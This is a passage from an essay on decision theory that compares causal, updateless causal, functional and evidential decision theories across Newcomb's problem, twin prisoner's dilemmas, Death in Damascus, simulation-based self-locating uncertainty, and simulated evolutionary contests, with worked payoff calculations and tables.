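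*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives numbers for a related case. Death tells an agent in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Death chose his destination yesterday by perfectly predicting hers. A CDT agent can't settle on an answer. If she thinks it 90% likely that she will stay, she thinks Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, she thinks it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, and staying looks better. The two options balance only when her probability of staying is 50.05%.

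If Death examined the agent's existing disposition, both updateless agents stay, because they expect to die under either policy and staying saves them $1. Death might instead consult an appointment book written before the agent or any design for her existed, by someone who had worked out where agents of her kind would decide to go. The FDT agent still stays. The updateless CDT agent can't affect the entry, so she has the same problem as the CDT agent. Whichever city she expects to choose, the other one looks better. Updateless CDT therefore gives her no definite advice, although it did give definite advice in the earlier cases of disagreement.

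### When the theories differ

These cases suggest that the theories can give different advice when something computes or works out the output of the agent's decision function but is not physically downstream of the point where her policy first existed. The independently designed twin, the early predictor and the old appointment book are examples. The predictor who examines the agent, the driver who reads her face and the twin built from the same whiteboard also respond to her decision function, but they are downstream of that point, so agents following either theory take them into account.

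The smoking lesion shows why correlation alone isn't enough. The lesion tends to accompany one decision and isn't downstream of the policy, but it doesn't compute anything, so both agents ignore it. If we count the lesion as part of the policy, the theories differ, because the lesion then changes with Π and not with F. They could differ in the same way if a predictor looked only at the length of a program's source code, and programs that one-box were usually shorter. An updateless CDT agent who intervened on her code might take one box so as to have had shorter code. An FDT agent would take both, since a function's output doesn't determine the length of the program that computes it. The rule therefore needs a second clause for physical side effects of the policy that don't depend on the function's output.

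In the table, a dagger (†) marks a verdict calculated above from the theory's formula. The unmarked verdicts come from Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett, MacAskill, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and MacDermott and colleagues. Under the act-level reading, updateless CDT gives the same advice as CDT in every row.

| Dilemma | Is what responds to her decision downstream of her policy? | CDT | Updateless CDT, act-level | Updateless CDT, policy-level | FDT |
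|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Yes | Takes both | Takes both† | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, after the rescue | Yes | Refuses | Refuses† | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Yes | Refuses | Refuses† | Pays | Pays† |
| Smoking lesion, separate from the policy | Nothing responds to it | Smokes | Smokes† | Smokes | Smokes |
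| Bomb, if the simulation saw a bomb | Yes | Right box† | Right box† | Left box† | Left box |
| Twins built from one original | Yes | Defects | Defects† | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Twins designed independently | No | Defects | Defects† | Defects | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction older than the agent | No | Takes both† | Takes both† | Takes both† | Takes one† |
| Death in Damascus, book older than the agent | No | No stable answer | No stable answer† | No stable answer† | Stays† |

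## Simulated copies and near copies

FDT and updateless CDT disagree when something computes the agent's decision function but isn't causally affected by her physical policy. If modelling the agent as an algorithm explains this disagreement, an agent who thinks of herself as a physical object should be unable to reach FDT's answers in these cases. But she seems able to reach them when the predictor runs simulations. An agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm should also be able to cooperate with the agents she is likely to meet, few of whom will be exact copies of her.

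### An agent who may be the simulation

In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines someone who lets a stray memory decide how many boxes to take. She recalls a summer camp, a counsellor named Andrew and a candy bar, counts 27 letters, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor who can foresee that choice could foresee anything else about her, so Aaronson concludes that the predictor must be running a complete copy of her. The copy has the same thoughts, so she can't tell whether she is the copy.

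This is self-locating uncertainty, or not knowing which of several indistinguishable instances one is. It can lead a CDT agent to take one box. Suppose she cares only about the money the real agent receives, and let c be the probability she assigns to being the simulation. As a CDT agent, she treats the other instance's act as fixed.

- If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. The real agent ends up $1,000,000 richer, however many boxes the real agent takes.
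- If she is the real agent, the contents are already settled, and taking one box costs her $1,000.

One-boxing is therefore better when

c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which means when c is greater than 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the case where she thinks the two possibilities equally likely. One-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing.

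The agent doesn't have to think of herself as an algorithm. She can believe that she is one physical object and be unsure whether that object is a brain in front of the boxes or part of the predictor's computer, as long as she accepts that a computer could have thoughts like hers. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* arrived at the same argument independently, and in the comments on that post Neal treats the real agent and the simulation as two people making two decisions. He compares the agent to someone who knows that she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. CDT can handle that uncertainty, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't handle the agent's uncertainty about whether she is the simulation.

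The argument also works in some cases where CDT usually disagrees with both updateless theories. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the predictor runs a simulation only if the coin lands heads, and tells the simulated agent that it landed tails. An agent who hears that the coin landed tails should think she is equally likely to be real or simulated. If she is the simulation, paying gains the real agent $10,000. If she is real, paying costs her $100. The expected value of paying is therefore ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent calculates the same figure from her prior, while the CDT agent calculates it after updating on everything she has heard.

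Suppose the boxes are transparent and a perfectly accurate predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box. If she expects to take both boxes, she should infer that the real box will be empty, so seeing a full box means she is the simulation. If she expects to leave the $1,000, she could be the simulation or the real agent. In both cases, leaving the $1,000 looks better to her. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that even a small chance of being simulated is enough, because one-boxing might multiply the final payoff by 1,000.

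Self-locating uncertainty can help even where updateless CDT fails to match FDT. An updateless CDT agent takes both boxes when someone made the prediction on paper thirty years before anyone designed her. If the predictor had instead run a faithful simulation back then, a CDT agent could wonder whether she was that simulation. If she were, her act would cause the prediction, and this possibility would lead her to take one box.

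### How likely is it that she is simulated?

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, and who starts by tossing a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the closed box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, the predictor simulates the agent and bases the prediction on what the simulation does. The agent faces the boxes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, so when she faces them she has to decide how likely each result is.

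This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Halfers" say that waking gives her no evidence about the coin. A halfer in front of the boxes gives tails a probability of one half and splits it equally between the two instances, so she is one quarter confident that she is the simulation. "Thirders" count the instances she should expect to exist and treat the three places she might be as equally likely, so a thirder is one third confident that she is the simulation. Taking one box is worth $249,250 more than taking both to the halfer, and about $332,667 more to the thirder.

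Thirders and halfers disagree about what to do only when the predictor rarely runs a simulation. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random. Judged in advance, a policy of one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by s and costs $1,000, so it pays when s is above 0.1%. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is s/(1 + s), which is above the 1/1001 needed to favour one-boxing when s is above the same 0.1%. A halfer's credence is s/2, so she takes both boxes until s is almost 0.2%. At s = 0.1% the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, and EDT recommends one box when accuracy is above that level.

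So a CDT agent can match the policy that looks best in advance if she counts her instances as thirders do. But CDT may also allow other policies, as in the version of Bomb where the simulated agent sees a bomb. Suppose the agent expects to take the right box if she sees a bomb. The real agent will then see one too, so she thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated. Taking the left box would save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation but kill her if she is real. She therefore takes the right box, as she expected.

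Now suppose she expects to take the left box. The predictor will then almost never put a bomb in the real left box, so when she sees a bomb she is almost certain that she is the simulation. Taking the left box saves the real agent $100 and has about one chance in a trillion trillion of killing her. She therefore takes the left box, again as she expected, unless she values her life at more than about $100 trillion trillion. Self-locating uncertainty leads her to FDT's answer only if she already expected to give it.

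### Where the argument fails

Carlsmith argues that this kind of uncertainty does not save CDT. He first objects that the defence assumes the simulation cares about the real agent. If each instance cares only about itself, a simulation that the predictor is about to switch off gains nothing from the boxes. Suppose such an agent thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and is 99% confident that both instances will take both boxes. Taking one box is worth $10,000 to her if she is real and nothing if she is simulated, an average of $5,000. Taking both is worth an average of $5,500, so she takes both.

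Aaronson stipulates that the simulation wants to maximise the real agent's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it may be a weak point. The assumption is natural if the agent wants a hospital to receive the money, because the simulation will want the same hospital to have it, but less natural if she wants to spend the money herself.

An FDT agent takes one box even if she cares only about her own instance, because her function's output determines what both the simulation and the real agent do. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, one-boxing is worth ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and two-boxing ½ × $1,000 = $500. An updateless CDT agent gets the same figures by intervening on the policy that the predictor copied. A selfish CDT agent treats the other instance's act as fixed, so she can't both cause a good prediction and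 collect the money herself.

The argument also requires that the agent can't tell when she is in the simulation. Carlsmith imagines a simulated room with a sign saying that it is a simulation. An agent who saw the sign would take one box, so the predictor would expect the real agent to do the same. But the real agent, who didn't see the sign, would take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. FDT agents would exploit the sign too, since they can choose different acts for different observations. A predictor who relies on a simulation therefore has to hide from the agent whether she is the simulated one, or at least ensure that the difference doesn't affect her choice.

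Many predictors don't run simulations. A commenter called Wolfgang told Aaronson that the predictor only has to foresee which boxes someone will take, and might do so by modelling a small part of her brain. He added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor could check whether people had heard of it and accepted it. The closed box would then usually be full without anyone being simulated, and everyone would do better to take both boxes.

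Aaronson answered the first point by defining a complete emulation of a person as anything that can predict her behaviour. He had already argued that a perfect simulation of a person is that person, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. His definition extends the argument to predictors who don't run ordinary simulations, but the argument then loses the physicalism that made it interesting. If an agent might be a page of calculations because the calculations give her answer, she is close to thinking of herself as an algorithm.

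Carlsmith's other main example is the twin dilemma. A CDT agent may not know which twin she is, but defecting earns her $1,000 more either way. If she cared equally about both twins, she would cooperate, because cooperating gives the other twin $1,000,000. She would do so even if she knew which twin she was, so her uncertainty makes no difference. Carlsmith adds that even if the twins wore hats of different colours or wanted different things, she should still cooperate if their choices were closely enough correlated. He also reports that uncertainty about being a simulation isn't what makes one-boxing seem right to him, though this is a report of his intuition and doesn't refute the argument.

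### Beliefs chosen to fit the policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the approach extends if an agent can also have some credence in being something other than a literal simulation. In their model, parts of the world called dependants act according to policies that depend on the agent's own, where a policy is a set of probabilities for the available acts. The agent has beliefs about which dependant she might be. CDT permits her to follow a policy if, while expecting to follow it, she would have no causal reason to depart from it.

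If the dependence is smooth, their main result says that CDT combined with suitable beliefs permits a policy π exactly when, for every act a,

∂E(U | π) / ∂π(a) ≤ 0.

The expression on the left is the rate at which expected utility, judged in advance, changes as the agent shifts her policy slightly towards a. The best policy always passes this test, because no small change can improve on it. Other policies can pass too, since the test covers only small changes and a large one might still be an improvement.

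In one example, identical twins Dorothea and Theodora each get 3 units of utility if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

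This is exactly how Theodora would behave if, each time she woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, and give a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. Cooper and colleagues find that CDT then permits three policies:

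| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected utility, judged in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 36% | about 1.68 |
| about 88% | about 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the second is the worst. If Dorothea expects to defect, CDT gives her no reason to change, even though the best policy is worth more. An updateless agent who compared whole policies using the same formula would choose the last one.

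Cooper and colleagues suggest that, even if Theodora isn't running any simulations, an agent might identify with whatever reliably acts as the agent does, on the grounds that only its behaviour or function matters. In one appendix they consider twins who wear shoes of different colours. If Dorothea could have credence only in being someone whose shoes match the ones she sees, she couldn't have any credence in being Theodora, and CDT might not permit the best policy. They therefore let an agent have credence in being someone who sees something different.

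That is difficult to accept as an ordinary belief about where one is, because Dorothea can see where she is. She might mean that her reasoning also takes place in Theodora, but then she has adopted much of the algorithmic picture and expressed it as probabilities. The beliefs also aren't unique, since infinitely many sets of weights fit the same problem in the version of the theory without simulations. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, which is a different aim from finding what Dorothea's evidence supports.

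Their approach also has a formal limit, because suitable beliefs may not exist if a tiny change in the agent's policy can cause a sudden jump in what others do. For example, a predictor might fill the box only for agents who one-box with probability 1. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for at least one problem with such a jump, CDT does not permit the best policy under any theory of self-location that meets two conditions. The first is that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and expects her act to make that copy's matching act more likely. The second is that she gives no credence to being in a situation that never arises.

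This approach and FDT can recommend the same act for different reasons. Cooper and colleagues note that an agent who may be a simulation influences either the prediction or the real choice, but not both, whereas an FDT agent supposes that both change together. A physicalist can therefore reach the same answers as FDT when there is a real simulation that she can't distinguish from herself and that shares her goals. Without such a simulation, she has to adopt more and more of the algorithmic view of the agent to reach those answers.

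### Two approximations of the same theory

The algorithmic picture has trouble with twins who are similar but not identical. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, the players are perfect psychological twins, so a single function determines what both do. SMK (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, considers two agents who both try to follow FDT but implement it slightly differently. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they use estimates and shortcuts, and two agents are unlikely to choose exactly the same ones.

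In place of the single function that perfect twins share, SMK draws the ideal version of the theory at the top and gives each agent her own approximation of it:

- ideal FDT → F₁ → agent's act
- ideal FDT → F₂ → twin's act

The agent chooses the output of F₁. Intervening on F₁ removes the arrow to it from ideal FDT, so the intervention changes her act but not F₂. She therefore can't affect her twin, and defecting gains her $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons in the same way about F₂, so both defect.

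If an evidential agent using this diagram learned that F₁ outputs "cooperate", she would instead take that as evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about F₂. SMK concludes that updateless EDT is better than FDT at securing cooperation between similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions more recent work by Oesterheld and colleagues that extends this kind of reasoning by giving each agent a score for how similar the other is.

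SMK considers several ways FDT agents might still cooperate. In one, both follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases and approximate it only in hard ones. If a simple prisoner's dilemma is easy enough for both, one shared function would determine both acts. But SMK treats a function as an enormous table that lists an act for every situation, so a difference in even one situation would give the agents different functions. To share a function, they would have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in exactly the same place. They could avoid this problem by treating every situation as a separate function, but SMK doubts that real situations divide up so neatly, or that real agents know all of them.

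There might also be an obvious way to approximate the theory, which both agents would choose without consulting each other. SMK answers that this method would have to be implausibly precise. An agent with more computing power would also have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. Or, instead of starting from an ideal theory, two developers could give their programs a few sensible principles and let the programs improve over time. SMK allows that this might make even evidential cooperation harder, since small differences at the start could grow.

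One suggestion is that each agent could reason as though she were choosing ideal FDT's output. Both approximations depend on ideal FDT, so changing its output would affect both agents. SMK thinks this would still fail. Each agent would imagine herself as ideal FDT playing against an approximator that imagined itself as ideal FDT playing against another ideal agent. These are different games, and ideal FDT can give a different answer in each. An agent who expected her opponent to cooperate in the second game would defect in the first. Both agents would reason this way and defect. SMK is less sure of this reply than of the others, because nobody has formally worked out what such reasoning would involve.

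The difficulty raised by an imperfect twin does not always arise with a predictor. If a predictor builds a rough model of the agent, the model approximates the agent's own approximation, so it lies downstream of F₁. SMK thinks FDT would probably recommend taking one box in that case. But a predictor who was simply a good psychologist, and modelled how people like the agent think, might raise the same difficulty.

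### How much similarity the payoffs require

SMK also considers that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation, but argues that there are so many possible approximations that the probability of this "would not suffice". The post gives no threshold, but the payoffs in the twin dilemma determine one.

Whatever the agent does, her twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her. Whatever the twin does, defecting gains the agent $1,000. Let d be the amount by which she thinks the twin's chance of cooperating rises if she supposes that she cooperates rather than defects. The advantage of cooperating is then

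$1,000,000 × d − $1,000,

so she should cooperate if d is greater than 0.1%. The theories use the same threshold but calculate d differently.

For a CDT agent, d is always zero. Let s be the probability that an FDT agent's twin computes exactly the same function as she does. If it does, then on the supposition that she makes a given choice, the twin is certain to make the same one. If it computes a different function and everything else is independent, her supposition doesn't affect the twin. So for her d equals s, and she cooperates if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the functions are identical.

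Let m be the probability that an EDT agent's act matches her twin's, and suppose m is the same whichever act she chooses. The twin's chance of cooperating is m if she cooperates and 1 − m if she defects, so d is 2m − 1. She cooperates if m is above 50.05%.

SMK's argument therefore shows that two FDT agents will defect in this dilemma only if each thinks the chance of exact identity is at most one in a thousand. The number of possible approximations doesn't establish that the chance is that low. There are infinitely many ways to write a program that sorts a list, but two working programs will usually compute the same function, and many people use the same ready-made one. Two agents who each think there is a 1% chance of identity will both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, even if their functions turn out to be different.

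SMK's conclusion is more plausible when there is less to gain from cooperating. With Dorothea and Theodora's payoffs, and only one decision each, a player always gains 2 units by defecting and 3 from the other player's cooperation. An FDT agent would cooperate only if s were above two thirds, and an EDT agent only if m were above five sixths. Few separately designed agents could be that confident that they compute the same function.

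*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) disagrees with SMK about what FDT can do with similar functions. It considers two agents whose decisions are "80% correlated" and says that when an FDT agent sets her output to "cooperate", her opponent's act becomes "cooperate" with probability 0.8. With the original payoffs, cooperating would be worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. These values depend on the assumption that the whole correlation reflects dependence on the agent's function, which may be false.

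The same 80% rate of matching can arise in several ways:

| Why the acts match 80% of the time | FDT's value for d | FDT | EDT's value for d | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a 60% chance of the same function; otherwise the twin tosses a coin | 0.6 | Cooperates | 0.6 | Cooperates |
| Each agent separately follows the ideal theory about 89% of the time, and neither knows what it recommends | 0 | Defects | 0.6 | Cooperates |
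| As above, but both know what the ideal theory recommends | 0 | Defects | 0 | Defects |

In the first case the FDT agent gets the figures in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, because the correlation comes entirely from the chance that the two agents are identical. The second case is SMK's, with the added assumption that the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act. An EDT agent cooperates because her own act is evidence about the ideal theory. An FDT agent loses that benefit even though she thinks of herself as an algorithm. In the third case an EDT agent loses it too, because her act gives her no new evidence about what her twin will do. SMK allows for this exception by requiring that nothing "screens off" one agent's act from the other's.

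The part of the benefit that comes from exact identity therefore depends on the algorithmic picture. In the second case that part is zero, and the whole expected gain of $599,000 from cooperating depends on using evidential suppositions instead of causal ones. An EDT agent who thinks of herself as a single physical object can also get this gain.

### How much has to be the same

SMK points out that a physicalist could also treat identity as a kind of control, perhaps by counting two bodies as one agent if they share every physical property except location. A CDT agent who thought this would cooperate with a perfect physical copy, because the copy would be her. But if one room were painted a slightly different colour, the bodies would no longer be identical and she would defect. SMK regards exact functions as similarly fragile, though less so, since a function can stay the same when the paint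 and even the hardware change.

Whether an FDT agent cooperates with a near copy depends on what counts as the same function. Suppose a company ships the same FDT program to two customers, and each changes a few settings that have nothing to do with prisoner's dilemmas. The two programs then play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. If a function is a table covering every possible situation, the programs now compute different functions, and an agent certain of this would defect. If the relevant function is only the part that deals with this kind of dilemma, the programs still share it, and the agent would cooperate.

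An updateless CDT agent might cooperate in either case. If the program the company originally shipped still represents her policy for this dilemma, intervening on it changes both copies. For near copies with a common origin, a physicalist may therefore cooperate more easily than an FDT agent who takes a strict view of functions. An FDT agent could take a looser view, but she would need a reason for it other than that it lets her cooperate.

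Charlie Steiner, who left the only comment on SMK's post, thought the argument took the rules for drawing functions too seriously. In his view, an agent adds functions to her diagram to get a good practical model of what happens when she decides, and agents who care about different things may draw them differently. This makes it easier for an FDT agent to cooperate with someone similar, since she can include whatever they have in common in one function. But knowing she is an algorithm then doesn't tell her which algorithm to treat as herself, and in SMK's dilemma that choice can determine whether she expects $1,000,000 or $1,000.

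## What a simulated contest between the theories measures

Decision theories are harder to enter in a simulated contest than the programs in Axelrod's tournaments were. Those programs specified a move for every history of play, but a theory gives a move only after someone has described the situation, drawn the agent's diagram and chosen her prior. A designer who wants FDT and updateless CDT to compete must make these choices first, and some of them determine the winner.

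### What the designer has to choose

The ranking in a simulated contest depends on how often each dilemma occurs, unless one theory does at least as well as the other in every dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win in every setting. They also note that a person could beat both CDT and EDT by switching between them on the right days, if she knew which days those were. FDT and updateless CDT agree about most of the standard cases, so a contest made up of the transparent Newcomb problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging would end in a tie however long it ran.

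The designer also has to decide when scoring starts. In one example, a transparent box holds either $1 or $100. If the predictor expects the agent to leave a lone $1, she puts in $100 with 99% probability and $1 otherwise. If she expects the agent to take it, she reverses those chances. If scoring starts before the box is filled, an agent who would leave the $1 can expect $99, and an agent who would take it can expect $1.99. But if scoring starts when the agent sees $1 in the box, leaving it earns nothing and taking it earns $1.

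Critics of updateless theories prefer the later start, because by then the $100 is no longer on offer. They can also argue that a score with the earlier start should cover every game the agent might have met, including games that reward people for taking the $1, because she had never heard of this game before she saw the box. Defenders reply that her policy can depend on the rules she learns, so she can leave the $1 under these rules and take it under others. She loses only if someone punishes her for having such a policy.

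The blogger omnizoid sums up the critics' view by saying that FDT may describe the type of agent one would want to be, but gives terrible advice to someone already in a particular situation. Heighn replies in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that what kind of agent to be and what to do are the same question, since the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it. That is true, but it doesn't settle when scoring should start. The procedure that takes the $1 is the better one to have if scoring starts when the agent sees the $1, and the worse one if scoring starts earlier. Both FDT and updateless CDT agents leave the $1, so changing when scoring starts affects how they rank against CDT but not against each other.

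When a round involves twins, the designer can score them singly or together. Two cooperating twins earn $2,000,000 between them, so scoring by pairs doubles the weight of a twin round relative to a round with one agent. The agents' goals matter more. An agent who cares equally about both twins cooperates even under CDT, so if the designer tells both agents to maximise the pair's total, an updateless CDT agent will cooperate without any change to her diagram. If the designer adds up the pair's winnings but leaves each agent selfish, the designer is scoring them on a goal they don't have.

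A commenter on Schwarz's post compared dilemmas to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. Each theory would become a program that outputs a strategy, and each dilemma a program that scores the strategy. The commenter claimed that only FDT would pass every test. Schwarz replied that FDT is still only a sketch and that someone must decide what counts as passing. The designer also has to draw FDT's diagrams by hand until someone finds a general method for drawing them.

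### A small contest

The contest below is an illustration. It uses Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs for the twin dilemma. Scoring starts before any agent observes anything, and each agent counts separately. Twins always follow the same theory.

In a round with independently designed twins, each FDT agent gets $1,000,000 and each updateless CDT agent gets $1,000, so FDT leads by $999,000 per agent. If the twins come from one original, updateless CDT agents cooperate too, so the lead is zero.

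If the designer gives the updateless CDT agent the logical graph that MacDermott and colleagues describe, with an arrow from her policy to her twin's, then intervening on her policy also changes her twin's. She therefore cooperates, and the gap between her and the FDT agent disappears. If the designer instead adds a node for the decision function, she must intervene on that node rather than on her physical policy, or she will still defect. With either change she reasons as an FDT agent does, so the contest no longer compares two different agents.

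So far FDT can only gain from extra rounds. Schwarz describes a case, Procreation, in which it loses. An agent is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather exist miserably than not exist at all.

Suppose a childless life is worth $1,000,000, a life as a miserable parent $900,000, and never existing $0. If an FDT agent's function outputs "have a child", her father had one too, so she exists and gets $900,000. If it outputs "don't", there is some probability n that her father didn't either, so her expected payoff is (1 − n) × $1,000,000. She therefore has a child whenever n is above 10%.

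An updateless CDT agent in the same position can't affect her father's choice, because nothing represented her policy when he chose. He followed FDT and had a child, so she exists. She remains childless and gets $1,000,000.

| Round | FDT | Updateless CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor examined the agent | $990,000 | $990,000 | $0 |
| Twins built from one original | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
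| Twins designed independently | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Procreation, father follows FDT | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | −$100,000 |

After t rounds with independent twins and k rounds of Procreation, FDT's total lead is

$999,000 × t − $100,000 × k.

In a contest with nine rounds of Procreation and one twin round, FDT finishes $99,000 ahead. With a tenth round of Procreation, updateless CDT finishes $1,000 ahead. If being a miserable parent cost M dollars instead of $100,000, updateless CDT would lead whenever there were more than 999,000/M rounds of Procreation per twin round.

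### Whether Procreation counts

An updateless CDT agent avoids the loss only because her father follows FDT. Suppose the designer instead gives every entrant a father who follows the entrant's own theory. If an updateless CDT agent and her father both run a program from one source file, intervening on that file changes his choice as well as hers. She then has a child and gets $900,000, as the FDT agent does. If someone designed the father separately, he remains childless and she never exists. If scoring starts before his choice, she gets nothing and FDT leads by $900,000. If scoring covers only agents who exist, there are no updateless CDT agents to count, unless some of their fathers had children by mistake.

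One commenter on Schwarz's post made a related complaint, that the CDT and FDT agents face different payoffs. The CDT agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while the FDT agent in effect chooses between a miserable life and none. Heighn likewise says the case is unfair because it punishes people for following FDT and not for what they decide. Omnizoid replies that FDT agents could do better by following CDT. Heighn answers that they never had that option, since the only question was whether to have a child.

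Another commenter doubted that the father could have faced the same choice. The agent has a child because her own existence depends on the answer. Her father's existence would depend on it in the same way only if his own father had also followed FDT and faced the choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz responded that the agent needs only a reason to believe that her father's choice was the same. This rescues the story but weakens it as an objection to FDT. If her belief is false, she loses because of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only when the agent's beliefs are accurate. If she learns that her father's situation was different, his choice no longer depends on the same answer, and she can remain childless.

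A simpler case, which a commenter proposed and Schwarz tidied up, leaves out the ancestors and the question of who exists. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him she had read about FDT and worked out that under FDT he should return the $9. This amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid.

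If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 with $10 and returns the money. If he follows updateless CDT, he reasons that his policy had no influence on what Alice read, so he keeps all $20. Following FDT leaves him $9 worse off in each such round, although Alice would have paid any dog walker the same amount, whatever his theory. One round with independent twins would make up for 111,000 of these rounds, so the stakes in each kind of round matter as much as how often it occurs.

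### Populations and learners

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper ran a contest of this general kind. The main one had 10,000 agents, divided equally among FDT agents, Cooperators who always cooperate, and Defectors who always defect. The Defectors stood for CDT. In each generation the program paired agents at random 100 times for a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

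| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 7 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 10 | 4 |

Before choosing, each agent received a signal about the other's type that was right 90% of the time. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced, 1% died, and another 0.1% changed to a random type. Higher scores made an agent more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

An FDT agent in the opening generation cooperates only when the signal identifies the other player as FDT. Topper calculates average scores of 6.8 for FDT, 6.1 for the Defectors and 3.1 for the Cooperators. Against both Defectors and Cooperators, FDT agents score slightly lower than Defectors do, because they sometimes mistake an opponent for another FDT agent and cooperate. They make up for this by averaging 6.7 against each other, while a Defector averages 4.3 against them. Topper followed the population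 for 750 generations and reports that FDT came to dominate it.

The result depended on the signal's accuracy. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never cooperated and did no better than Defectors. At about 65%, FDT eventually took over. FDT also won in a run of 1,500 generations that began with a large majority of Defectors, but only because of the random changes of type. Without those changes, Defectors continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. Topper says that in the run with random changes, FDT agents began cooperating when the two groups were about equal. By the paper's formula, in a population of only these two types, FDT agents do better by cooperating once they make up 47% of the population if the signal is 65% accurate, but only 6.5% if it is 90% accurate.

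Topper did not include updateless CDT in the contest, but it would probably have tied with FDT. Agents reproduce by copying, so all agents of a type share an origin. An updateless CDT agent whose policy is the original code would therefore also cooperate on seeing her own type's signal. Any contest run on one computer is likely to have this limitation. To include twins that the theories treat differently, the designer would need programmers who independently wrote the same function, or would have to stipulate that they had.

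In a second simulation, 3,000 agents, half following FDT and half CDT, faced two transparent boxes, one holding up to 10,000 units and the other 1,000, with a 99% accurate predictor. An FDT agent can expect 9,910 units and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT dominated within 200 generations even when every agent began as a CDT agent. Topper then drew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. The program scored agents from before the prediction, so it also counted those who went on to see an empty box. If it had scored only agents who saw a full box, the CDT agents would have averaged 11,000 units and the FDT agents 10,000. Updateless CDT agents would again have matched FDT, so this simulation measures the benefit of choosing a policy by the prior and does not test whether an agent is an algorithm.

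Topper's third game shows how a designer can handicap a theory by accident. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random. The FDT agents account for everyone's guesses, including those of other FDT agents, but Topper has the CDT agents ignore other CDT agents' guesses. In the first round, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

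CDT doesn't require this omission. A CDT agent among thousands of players can predict that others like her will guess what she guesses, even if she thinks her guess doesn't affect theirs. If both groups reasoned this way, everyone who wasn't guessing at random would choose 20, and the theories would tie. Topper acknowledges that the CDT agents' reasoning is "perhaps rather shallow" and uses it as an approximation.

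A designer can let agents learn from their rewards instead of giving them a theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learners that estimate how much each act earns and favour the acts with the highest estimates. Rewards in their environments can depend on the learner's policy as well as its acts. They prove that such a learner can't settle on a policy unless the policy is ratifiable, meaning that every act it chooses is best given that the agent follows that policy.

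Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows how often the learner takes one box but can't foresee individual choices. While the learner mostly takes one box, the closed box is usually full. It is just as likely to be full when the learner experiments by taking both, so those experiments earn $1,000 more on average. The learner therefore shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor stops filling the box, and the learner's winnings fall sharply. Two-boxing still earns $1,000 more than one-boxing at every stage, so the learner's estimates give it no reason to return to one-boxing.

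Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting but that some learners can't converge to it. The Death in Damascus problem suggests how this could happen. A learner who usually stays finds that fleeing gives better results, and one who usually flees finds the reverse, so a learner may keep switching between the two.

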